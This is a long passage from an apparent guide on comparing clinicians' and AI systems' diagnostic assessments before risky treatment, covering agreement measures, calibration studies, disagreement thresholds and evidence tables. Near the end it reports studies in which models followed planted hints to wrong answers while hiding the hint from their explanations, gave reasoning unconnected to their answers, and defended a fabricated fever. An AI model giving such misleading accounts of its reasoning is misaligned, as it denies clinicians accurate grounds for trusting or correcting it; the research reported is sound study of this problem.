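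Coded terminologies can help determine whether two diagnoses match. SNOMED CT, which many electronic records use, gives each condition a code, attaches its synonyms, and links it to the broader conditions it belongs to. A program can follow those links from Legionella pneumonia up to pneumonia and determine that the second includes the first. ICD-10, which hospitals use for statistics and billing, is less suitable. One common shortcut treats two diagnoses as the same if their ICD-10 codes share the first three characters. This separates pneumonia of unknown cause (J18) from Legionnaires' disease (A48), but merges aortic dissection with an aortic aneurysm that has not ruptured (both I71). Nkansah and colleagues had their reviewers compare the wording of diagnoses instead of the codes, and pass uncertain matches to a senior physician.

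### Where automated matching goes wrong

Large studies can't have a physician check every pair of diagnoses, so most use a language model instead. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, combined the verdicts of five language models with ICD-10 codes and measures of wording similarity. The resulting program was 98% accurate on 1,469 test pairs.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because most pairs were different conditions. The paper's other figures imply that only about a tenth were true matches, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 90% of the time. About 9% of the matches the program declared were wrong, and it missed about 10% of the real ones. The published examples even include a match between pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, and interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder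 condition.

Judge models can also be too strict. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a judge model checked medical claims against source texts and sometimes rejected a correct claim because the source used a different term for a closely related condition. Negation can also cause errors, because a search for "embolism" will match a note that reads "embolism ruled out". The *MedRoundsQA* instructions therefore require the judge to mark ruled-out diagnoses as incorrect.

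A vague entry can inflate agreement if the judge is allowed to match it more than once. For example, "heart disease" on one list might match three separate conditions on the other. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from emergency-department records, prevents this by allowing each diagnosis to match at most one on the other list. A second model re-scored 6,975 pairs of lists and found the same number of matches as the original scoring model in 89.7% of them. In a manual review of 100 cases, the count was the same as the original model's in 94. Two judges can reach the same count by matching different diagnoses, so agreement on the matches themselves may be lower.

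Error rates of this size are tolerable when averaging over thousands of cases but less so in an alert about one patient, because perhaps one alert in ten or more could come from a bad match. The clinician can correct a bad match in seconds if the display keeps the original wording of both the clinician's and the AI system's diagnoses.

Lists of different lengths are also hard to compare. A hurried clinician may write three conditions while a model writes ten. The clinician may have rejected a missing condition or never thought of it, and in the second case, treating its probability as zero creates a false disagreement. A fixed form solves most of this. It would include a few rows for the dangerous causes of the complaint and one for "something else", and the clinician and the AI system would both fill it in before seeing each other's answers. The form does remind the clinician of dangerous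 causes such as dissection, so the assessment is not completely unaided, but the reminder does not depend on the AI system's answers.

### Measures that compare lists

The simplest measure is whether both lists have the same leading diagnosis. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k entries that the two lists have in common. The Jaccard index is the number of conditions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a clinician's three conditions all appear among a model's ten, the Jaccard index is only 0.3, although the lists don't contradict each other.

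Rank-biased overlap takes order into account and gives the most weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the agreement on the first line, A₂ is the share of the first two entries that both lists contain, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. Identical lists score 1 if we assume the agreement on the last line would continue beyond it. With p at 0.5, an AI system that swapped embolism and dissection at the bottom of the clinician's list would score 0.96, while one that moved dissection from last place to first would score 0.33. Rank-biased overlap is therefore good for detecting a different leading diagnosis, but bad for detecting a small change in the rank of a dangerous condition near the bottom.

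Cohen's kappa measures agreement over many patients, after allowing for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a clinician and an AI system each put coronary syndrome first in 80 of 100 patients. They would agree on whether to put it first in about 68 patients by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree in 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa can't be calculated for a single patient, so it is useful for an audit but not at the bedside.

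Kopanichuk and colleagues list further problems with kappa. The standard version uses only the leading diagnosis. Extending it to several diagnoses inflates agreement, because long lists tend to overlap. Kappa also treats every pair of different labels as a complete disagreement, so "pneumonia" versus "Legionella pneumonia" counts the same as "pneumonia" versus "broken rib".

### Measures that compare probabilities

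Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two columns of probabilities and halves the result:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the chest-pain patient, the differences are 15, 4, 15 and 4 percentage points, so the distance is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance is also the largest gap between the two parties' probabilities for any group of conditions. Here that group is "embolism or dissection", which the clinician puts at 6% and the AI system at 25%.

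Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each column with the average of the two, m:

JSD = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1 bit, and the chest-pain columns are about 0.054 bits apart. One way to interpret this number is a guessing game in which someone tosses a coin to choose a column, draws a diagnosis at random using that column's probabilities, and tells you only the diagnosis. The divergence is the average amount of information the diagnosis gives you about which column it came from. One bit would identify the column every time, but 0.054 bits gives little help. With these columns, the best guesser would be right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignored the diagnosis.

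| Measure | Chest-pain result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same leading diagnosis | Yes | Everything below the first line |
| Top-3 overlap | 3 of 3 | Order within the three, and all probabilities |
| Jaccard index | 1 | Order and probabilities |
| Rank-biased overlap | 1 | Probabilities, and most changes near the bottom |
| Kappa | Needs many patients | Near-matches, and conditions below the first |
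| Total variation distance | 0.19 | Which conditions differ |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.054 bits | Which conditions differ |

The two rankings are identical, so every list measure shows complete agreement. The two probability measures show a modest difference, but neither singles out dissection. The next table splits both probability measures by condition and adds the ratio of the two parties' odds, dividing the larger by the smaller.

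| Condition | Gap in points | Share of total variation | Share of Jensen–Shannon divergence | Odds differ by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 15 | 39% | 14% | 1.8 |
| Benign cause | 4 | 11% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | 39% | 64% | 4.8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4 | 11% | 19% | 5.2 |

Total variation treats a difference of four percentage points in the probability of a strained muscle the same as one in the probability of aortic dissection. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to a difference when the probabilities are small, but most of its value here comes from embolism, which an anticoagulant would help. The ratio of the clinician's and the AI system's odds is largest for dissection.

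A different AI system could have the same total variation distance from the clinician while agreeing about dissection. If it gave coronary syndrome 79% and a benign cause 15%, and matched the clinician on the other two conditions, the distance would again be 0.19. An alarm based on total variation would treat the two systems alike, although only the first system's disagreement is a reason to hesitate before giving the anticoagulant.

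A formula that uses only probabilities cannot account for one condition being much more dangerous than another. Each dangerous diagnosis therefore needs its own comparison, showing the clinician's percentage, the AI system's percentage and the ratio of the odds. The percentages are needed because 0.1% against 0.5% gives a ratio of about 5, yet few clinicians would change a plan over that difference. Comparing one condition at a time also works for patients who may have two conditions at once, when the probabilities need not add up to 100%.

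### Whether clinicians' probabilities mean anything

A factor of 5.2 is informative only if the clinician's 1% and the AI system's 5% are real estimates. The usual test is calibration, which requires that about 20% of patients given a 20% probability have the condition.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. The survey described four patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the same cases 100 times each. The table shows the median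 answers.

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
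| Urinary infection, before urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

The clinicians' medians were too high in every row, and also after negative results. For pneumonia, much of the error was already there before the test. Applying the X-ray's true likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to their initial estimate of 80% gives 91%, not far from their final 95%. For cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), they also gave the stress test result far too much weight. Their estimates imply a likelihood ratio of 21, but the evidence supports one between 2 and 2.7.

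The survey also included a pure arithmetic question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. About 50 healthy people will test positive for each person who is ill, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that many practitioners are not used to thinking in probabilities. The survey's written cases were simple. The problem isn't confined to the US. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul overestimated the probabilities in all six scenarios.

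These results show that a clinician's percentage may be a rough expression of worry, and that a difference from the AI system may come partly from how the two use numbers. They don't show that the chest-pain clinician's 1% is too high. An emergency department could check its clinicians' estimates by recording them and comparing them with final diagnoses.

### Whether an AI system's probabilities mean anything

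Rodman and colleagues' study of GPT-4 is now mainly useful as history because the model is old. GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results. But after a positive stress test, both gave probabilities about 60 percentage points too high. Their estimates were almost the same, so comparing them would have shown no disagreement to discuss.

GPT-4's answers also varied less than the clinicians'. One patient had bacteria in his urine but no infection. After his urine culture came back positive, the middle half of GPT-4's 100 estimates of the probability of infection fell between 90% and 95%. A model can therefore give consistent answers that are wrong.

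Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) report the most direct figures for newer models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked each model to rate its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, across groups of answers with similar confidence. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

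| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its overconfidence made it the second worst calibrated. Averaged over the models, calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated in one specialty even if its overall calibration error is low.

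Boie and colleagues measured confidence in an answer the model had chosen from a short list of options, whereas the AI system's 5% in the chest-pain case is the probability of a condition it rates as unlikely. A model could be well calibrated at 90% and still be very poor at distinguishing 1% from 5%. Checking small probabilities takes many patients. Among 200 patients to whom the system gives a 5% chance of dissection, about ten should have one if 5% is right, and about two if the right figure is 1%. With 20 patients, the expected numbers are one and 0.2, so the check couldn't reliably tell the two figures apart.

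*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test on real patients, which used two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. The models were given the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. Their percentages were close to useless. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the models gave the higher percentage to the patient with the condition 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the patient's sex to the record reduced Llama3-70B's calibration error for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01, but the lower error is no reason for confidence in a model with so little ability to tell patients apart. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average rate of heart failure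 would be perfectly calibrated without helping to diagnose any of them.

### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and recalibration

A model's confidence can be measured by asking it for a percentage, or by running the same case many times and counting how often each diagnosis comes first. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, found that repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence, though it needs more computing. It also found that no wording of the request consistently improved calibration. Small models are especially bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters tend to report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

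*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In simulated consultations, the stated confidence of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 followed accuracy more reliably than sampling did as the models learned more about the patient. The two findings may be compatible, because this study measured correlation. A model that is always 30 points too confident can have a perfect correlation with accuracy and still be badly calibrated. Stated confidence might therefore show that a model has become surer even if the percentage is wrong.

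Measuring a model's confidence by how often its answers agree across repeated runs doesn't remove overconfidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that OpenAI's o1 and models from Google and DeepSeek were still overconfident on difficult clinical problems when confidence was measured this way.

Sampling can also miss rare, dangerous conditions. An AI system that consistently gives dissection a 5% probability will probably never rank it first, so counting leading diagnoses over 20 runs would give it 0%. It is better to ask for a probability for every condition in every run, then average them and record how much they vary. An estimate of 5% that varies between 4% and 6% is more consistent than one that varies between 0% and 20%, though not necessarily more accurate.

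Recalibration corrects the percentages using past results. If an AI system gives patients a 20% chance of having a condition but only 8% of them turn out to have it, the software can display 8% instead. Developers can also build the correction into the model. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes training methods that penalise the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right. Gao and colleagues trained a separate classifier on their language models' internal representations of each patient. Its calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.13, compared with 0.25 to 0.77 for the models' stated percentages. But a classifier trained directly on the patients' measurements, without a language model, did at least as well overall.

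For a hospital that can collect outcomes, recalibration looks like the most promising of these options because it uses the hospital's own patients. It cannot help if the percentages are unrelated to who is ill, and it may stop working when the model or the instructions change. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, can worsen calibration. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, found that adding worked examples to the instructions raised the models' confidence by an average of 13.75%, and that high confidence still did not guarantee a correct answer. A hospital should therefore keep the wording of its instructions constant and repeat the calibration check after each update.

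### How often clinicians disagree with each other

A gap between the clinician's and the AI system's probabilities is not a sign of anything unusual if two clinicians would often differ by as much. The largest recent comparison comes from image reading. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, and compared three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) with human readings and with each other. The overall rates of disagreement about whether a finding was present were nearly identical, but the rates for individual findings were not.

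| Finding | Human–human | AI–human | AI–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |

The AI models usually agreed with each other on whether an X-ray was normal, but often disagreed with humans. Using a second AI system to check the first would therefore have missed much of the disagreement with humans. For atelectasis, the models disagreed with each other more than with humans.

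The columns are not strictly comparable because the human–human rates come from 300 images in the *CheXthought* collection, while both AI rates come from 604 images in other collections. The radiologists could also open the original report after about two minutes, which probably made them agree more. Pneumothorax has the highest human–human disagreement rate of any finding, which is puzzling because the same project found near-perfect agreement about it on a larger set of 22,712 images, with a multi-reader kappa of 0.92. It would be unwise to use any of these percentages directly as a hospital's normal level of disagreement.

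Physicians also vary widely when they work from text. Kopanichuk and colleagues asked seven resident physicians to read 360 simulated medical chats and write three diagnoses for each. The physicians' agreement with each other varied more than any model's agreement with them, so the researchers divided each model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with each other. When agreement meant sharing at least one of the three diagnoses, the ratio was 1.16 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.92 for Llama-405B. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, the model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other. A model can score well by giving the most conventional answer, so a high ratio doesn't show that the model was right.

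Ulutaş, Altınışık and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance Between the Multidisciplinary Team and ChatGPT-4o Decisions*, compared GPT-4o with a hospital's team of specialists using written summaries of 47 real patients with autoimmune disease affecting the lungs. The model and the team disagreed about the clinical diagnosis in 16 patients (34%), with a kappa of 0.52. The team alone recommended further tests for ten patients, and the model alone recommended them for nine. The paper reports a kappa of 0.45 for this decision, but a yes-or-no decision with 19 disagreements in 47 patients can't have a kappa above about 0.19, so either the researchers scored it in finer categories or the figure is wrong.

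The 34% here is close to the overall *CheXthought* rates, but the tasks and definitions are too different for the match to mean much. Both studies suggest that sending an alert for every disagreement would produce far too many alerts for anyone to keep reading them.

### Setting a local alarm level

A hospital can measure its own normal level of disagreement. For chest pain, it could take 300 past records, cut each one off just before the first risky order, and have two clinicians and the AI system independently fill in the same form. The hospital could then compare how much two clinicians usually differ with how much a clinician and the AI system usually differ, for the same patients and the same conditions.

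Suppose, with invented figures, that two clinicians' odds for dissection differ by more than a factor of 4 in 10% of the records. An alarm set at a factor of 4 would then flag gaps that are unusual even between colleagues, including the 58-year-old's factor of 5.2. If the clinician and the AI system differ by more than a factor of 4 in 18% of records, the alarm would go off for about one chest-pain patient in six. The hospital could raise the threshold if its staff could not handle that many alarms.

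Each condition needs its own level because the *CheXthought* rates vary widely between findings. Levels might also vary between patients. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict from an X-ray how much its readers would disagree. The model predicted 36.0% on average, and the observed average was 31.8%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that the model can pick out the difficult images, because a model that predicted about a third for every image would do just as well on this comparison.

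The hospital should also check whether the alarm finds mistakes. A random sample of 300 chest-pain records may contain hardly any dissections, so the hospital would need to add records of past patients known to have had one and count how often the alarm would have gone off before the anticoagulant. It should leave these added records out when calculating how often the alarm interrupts people, because they would make dissection look much more common than it is.

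An alarm that goes off only for unusual gaps can miss dangerous cases. If clinicians' estimates for dissection routinely differ by a factor of 6, a factor of 5.2 won't set it off, yet this patient may still need a scan before the drug. For dangerous conditions, the alarm should therefore also go off whenever the two probabilities would lead to different next steps, however common the gap is.

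## Tracing a disagreement to the evidence behind it

The clinician's and the AI system's odds for aortic dissection differ by a factor of 5.2, which is a good reason to re-examine the case before giving the anticoagulant, but the factor doesn't show why they differ. One of them may have a fact that the other lacks, or a fact may be wrong. They may also weigh the same fact differently, or start from different estimates of how common dissection is. Each cause needs a different check, and writing both estimates as odds helps to identify the right one.

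### Splitting the gap

An assessor's final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each finding:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

In the chest-pain case, the clinician and the AI system both start from a 0.5% chance of dissection, which we suppose is the rate among chest-pain patients in this emergency department. The findings they both used, such as the patient's long-standing high blood pressure, double the odds. The AI system also used a line in the triage note, "abrupt tearing pain", which the clinician had not read.

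| | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Starting odds | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Findings both used | × 2 | × 2 |
| "Abrupt tearing pain" | not read | × 5.25 |
| Final odds | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Final probability | 1% | 5% |

The AI system's findings multiply the odds by 10.5 in total, and the clinician's multiply them by 2. Everything else cancels out, so the entire difference comes from one short line.

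The same final percentages could have arisen differently. If the AI system had started at 2.5% and never used the triage note, doubling its odds would also have given it about 5%. In that case, resolving the disagreement would require finding out what proportion of the department's chest-pain patients have a dissection, and rereading the note would not help.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if each finding adds new information. Pain that starts abruptly and pain that feels tearing probably occur in many of the same patients, so an assessor who gives each finding its own likelihood ratio counts some of the evidence twice. A final percentage doesn't show this error, but it is easy to spot once the assessor writes down the multipliers. Rough multipliers such as "about double" and "about five times" are enough to find the source of a gap this large.

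### Matching the check to the cause

When only one party has seen a fact in the triage note, asking the patient about it again is a better first step than showing it to the other party. The note is a hurried summary of what somebody said, and the patient is still in the room. A clinician who read the triage line and accepted it at face value would raise their estimate from 1% to 5%.

Suppose 42% of people with a dissection describe abrupt tearing pain, compared with 8% of other chest-pain patients. These invented figures give the likelihood ratio of 5.25 for such pain and 0.63 (58% over 92%) for its absence. If the patient now says the pain built up over an hour and felt like pressure, the probability of dissection drops to 0.6%. This is lower than either party's estimate, so a short conversation can change both. The clinician should ask an open question, such as how the pain began and what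 it felt like, because a patient who hears "was it tearing?" may just agree.

A fact can also be wrong, either in the record or in the AI system's account of it. A clinician can check by going back to the original entry, but this takes some care. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI system wrongly reported a fever and, when challenged, replied that the vignette described the patient as feeling febrile. The system may have misread a real line, in which case a search for the word "febrile" would have appeared to confirm the fever.

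If both parties have read "abrupt tearing pain" and still disagree, asking the patient again may not help. Suppose the clinician thinks such pain doubles the odds of a dissection and the AI system thinks it multiplies them by 10. They need research on how often people with and without dissections describe this pain. Sometimes the research will show that one of them is far off, as it did for the practitioners in the previous section who gave a positive stress test many times its proper weight. If the research supports any multiplier from 2 to 10, neither has an error to correct, and the clinician should treat the probability as between 2% and 9%.

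When the clinician and the AI system start from different estimates of how common a condition is, the best check is a local count. The group counted has to match the patient, because dissections may be much more common among patients admitted to a specialist heart centre than among everyone who comes to an emergency department with chest pain. An AI system's starting estimate may be too high for rare conditions if it learned largely from published cases, since unusual cases are more likely to be published. Giving the system the department's own rate and asking for a new estimate would show how much of the disagreement comes from the starting estimates.

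### An evidence table

An evidence table makes these checks easier by listing each finding, where it came from, and which diagnoses it favours or counts against. Unlike the synthesis view, it has a row for each finding instead of each diagnosis, so a missing or disputed fact has its own row. Part of a table for the chest-pain patient might look like this.

| Finding | Source | For | Against | Used by |
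|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abrupt tearing pain" | Triage note | Dissection | Benign cause | AI system |
| Long-standing high blood pressure | Medication list | Dissection, coronary syndrome | – | Both |
| Grey and sweating | Clinician's observation | All three dangerous causes | Benign cause | Both |
| Equal pulses at both wrists | Clinician's examination | – | Dissection (weakly) | Both |
| Whether the pain moved to the back | Not recorded | Dissection, if it did | Dissection (weakly), if it did not | Neither |

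The "used by" column shows that the disagreement comes from the triage note. The last row also matters because a model or a tired clinician can easily treat "not recorded" as "absent". Nobody has asked this patient about back pain, so its absence from the notes isn't evidence against dissection.

The source column should contain an exact quotation from the record and a link to the entry. Software can then check automatically that every quotation appears in the record, which catches facts that the AI system made up. It can't check whether the system interpreted the quotation correctly, so somebody still has to read the lines that most affect the diagnosis.

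Completing such a table for every condition would take too long in an emergency department. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight epilepsy physicians read ten short reports on real patients, gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three computer-generated explanations for each case. That took about an hour and a half, or nine minutes a case. It makes more sense for the AI system to draft the table and for the clinician to check only the rows for the disputed condition, which here is dissection.

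### Evidence without a recommendation

Most diagnostic software gives an answer and then a justification for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argued that this leads people either to ignore the software or to fixate on its answer. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, lets the clinician choose a hypothesis and then shows evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything.

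Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three likely ones, and the clinician picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, it lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes similar working software for images of skin lesions.

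The proposal rests partly on research into how experts decide. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. If this is right, a clinician who has already committed to coronary syndrome is well placed to benefit from a list of findings that don't fit that diagnosis.

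Two experiments have tested the idea, both with lay people and neither on a medical task. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, the software calculated a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log(LR) = log(odds after the finding) − log(odds before it)

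Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a person can add up the positive and negative weights for each price band. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without a prediction.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
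|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the software when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. The third group had the best score, by a small but statistically significant margin. But Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the software was wrong on half of them, which favors any design that makes people follow the software less. If the software were right on 90 of 100 houses and the rates in the table stayed the same, the third group would follow about two fewer wrong predictions than the first group and reject about six more correct ones.

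Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people open the evidence for and against a judgment. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants who could open the evidence had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for those with no help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. Chance could explain these differences. Only 63% of the people offered the evidence opened it in every round. Miller had warned of this problem, that somebody who ignores a recommendation may ignore evidence too.

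The case for trying this with clinicians is therefore mostly theoretical. Clinicians know far more about chest pain than the participants knew about strangers' incomes, and the stakes are higher, so they may take the evidence more seriously, but they may also have less time to read it.

Miller's design has a weakness before a risky action. A tool that highlights only likely options might leave out dissection at a 5% probability, and a clinician who puts the probability at 1% might never ask about it. The display should therefore always include the dangerous causes of the complaint. The AI system should still complete its own assessment before the clinician names a hypothesis, to avoid content steering.

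### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

An evidence table drafted by an AI system might list excellent reasons that had nothing to do with its 5% estimate. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A medically sound explanation can still be unfaithful, because a model can reach an answer through a shortcut and then justify it with sound medical reasons. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a model to explain itself can't ensure a faithful explanation.

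A clinician can test whether an AI system's answer depends on the evidence it cites by changing that evidence in the input and asking again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam-style medical questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then blanked out the part of the question that supported one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

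This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, and a model can lose one and still reach that answer. Afolabi and colleagues add that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but the two rates come from different questions. For ChatGPT-5, the improvement rate is based on the eight questions it first got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

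The second test is more convincing. When an added hint named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. In a hospital, a triage line such as "likely cardiac, for heparin" could have the same effect on an AI system, which might then cite only symptoms as its reasons.

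In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by swapping a patient's age or sex, negating a finding or reversing a word for severity. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic". A Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, which did not mention the new detail.

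Keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the written reasoning so often ignored the change. In some cases that is reasonable too, since a doctor wouldn't mention a patient's age if it made no difference. But Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and that models did as well without writing any. The 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers also tested three commercial models but couldn't see their reasoning, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to the systems a hospital would buy.

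An AI system can have a good record of correct diagnoses and still give explanations that don't reflect how it reached them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical models' explanations were often less faithful for correct answers than for wrong ones, and that a model can answer consistently even when it makes up its reasoning afterwards.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Across 3,033 pairings of cases with ten models, diagnosis and reasoning scores were closely correlated (0.85), and the paper interprets this as ruling out superficial pattern-matching. But the reasoning scores measured how well each explanation matched an expert panel's, so a model that guessed correctly and then wrote a good justification would score highly on both. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026)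 notes that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why it stated it.

For the chest-pain patient, the clinician can test the AI system's explanation instead of trusting it. The software can delete "abrupt tearing pain" from a copy of the record and rerun the model several times, since its answers vary. If the probability of dissection drops from 5% to about 1%, that line accounts for the disagreement. If it stays near 5%, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the starting estimate or in an ambulance report that repeats the complaint.

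The software has to compare probabilities in this test. Coronary syndrome would probably remain the leading diagnosis with or without the triage line, so checking only whether the leading diagnosis changed would miss the line's effect.

### When explanations persuade too well

Explanations, once a popular answer to the worry that clinicians would follow a bad model, offered little protection in a 2023 study. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction could have alerted clinicians that the model was using irrelevant features, but accuracy was still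 9.1 points below the baseline, and chance could explain the small improvement.

That study predates the use of language models for this kind of work, and highlighted images are a crude form of explanation. Highlights don't seem to add much when the model is good, either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw highlights, but this further gain was not significant.

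Citations to medical literature look more useful because a clinician can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

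The risk was in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When no source seemed to support the system's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the system's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously.

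Supportive citations were still a sign of a correct answer, but not a strong one. Three physicians rated 192 questions. Calculated from the paper's percentages, most raters saw support for 143 of the system's 168 correct answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A clinician who treats a relevant-looking citation as settling the question therefore gives it far too much weight. For example, a source can accurately describe the pain of aortic dissection without showing that this patient has it.

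### What the clinician knows that the record lacks

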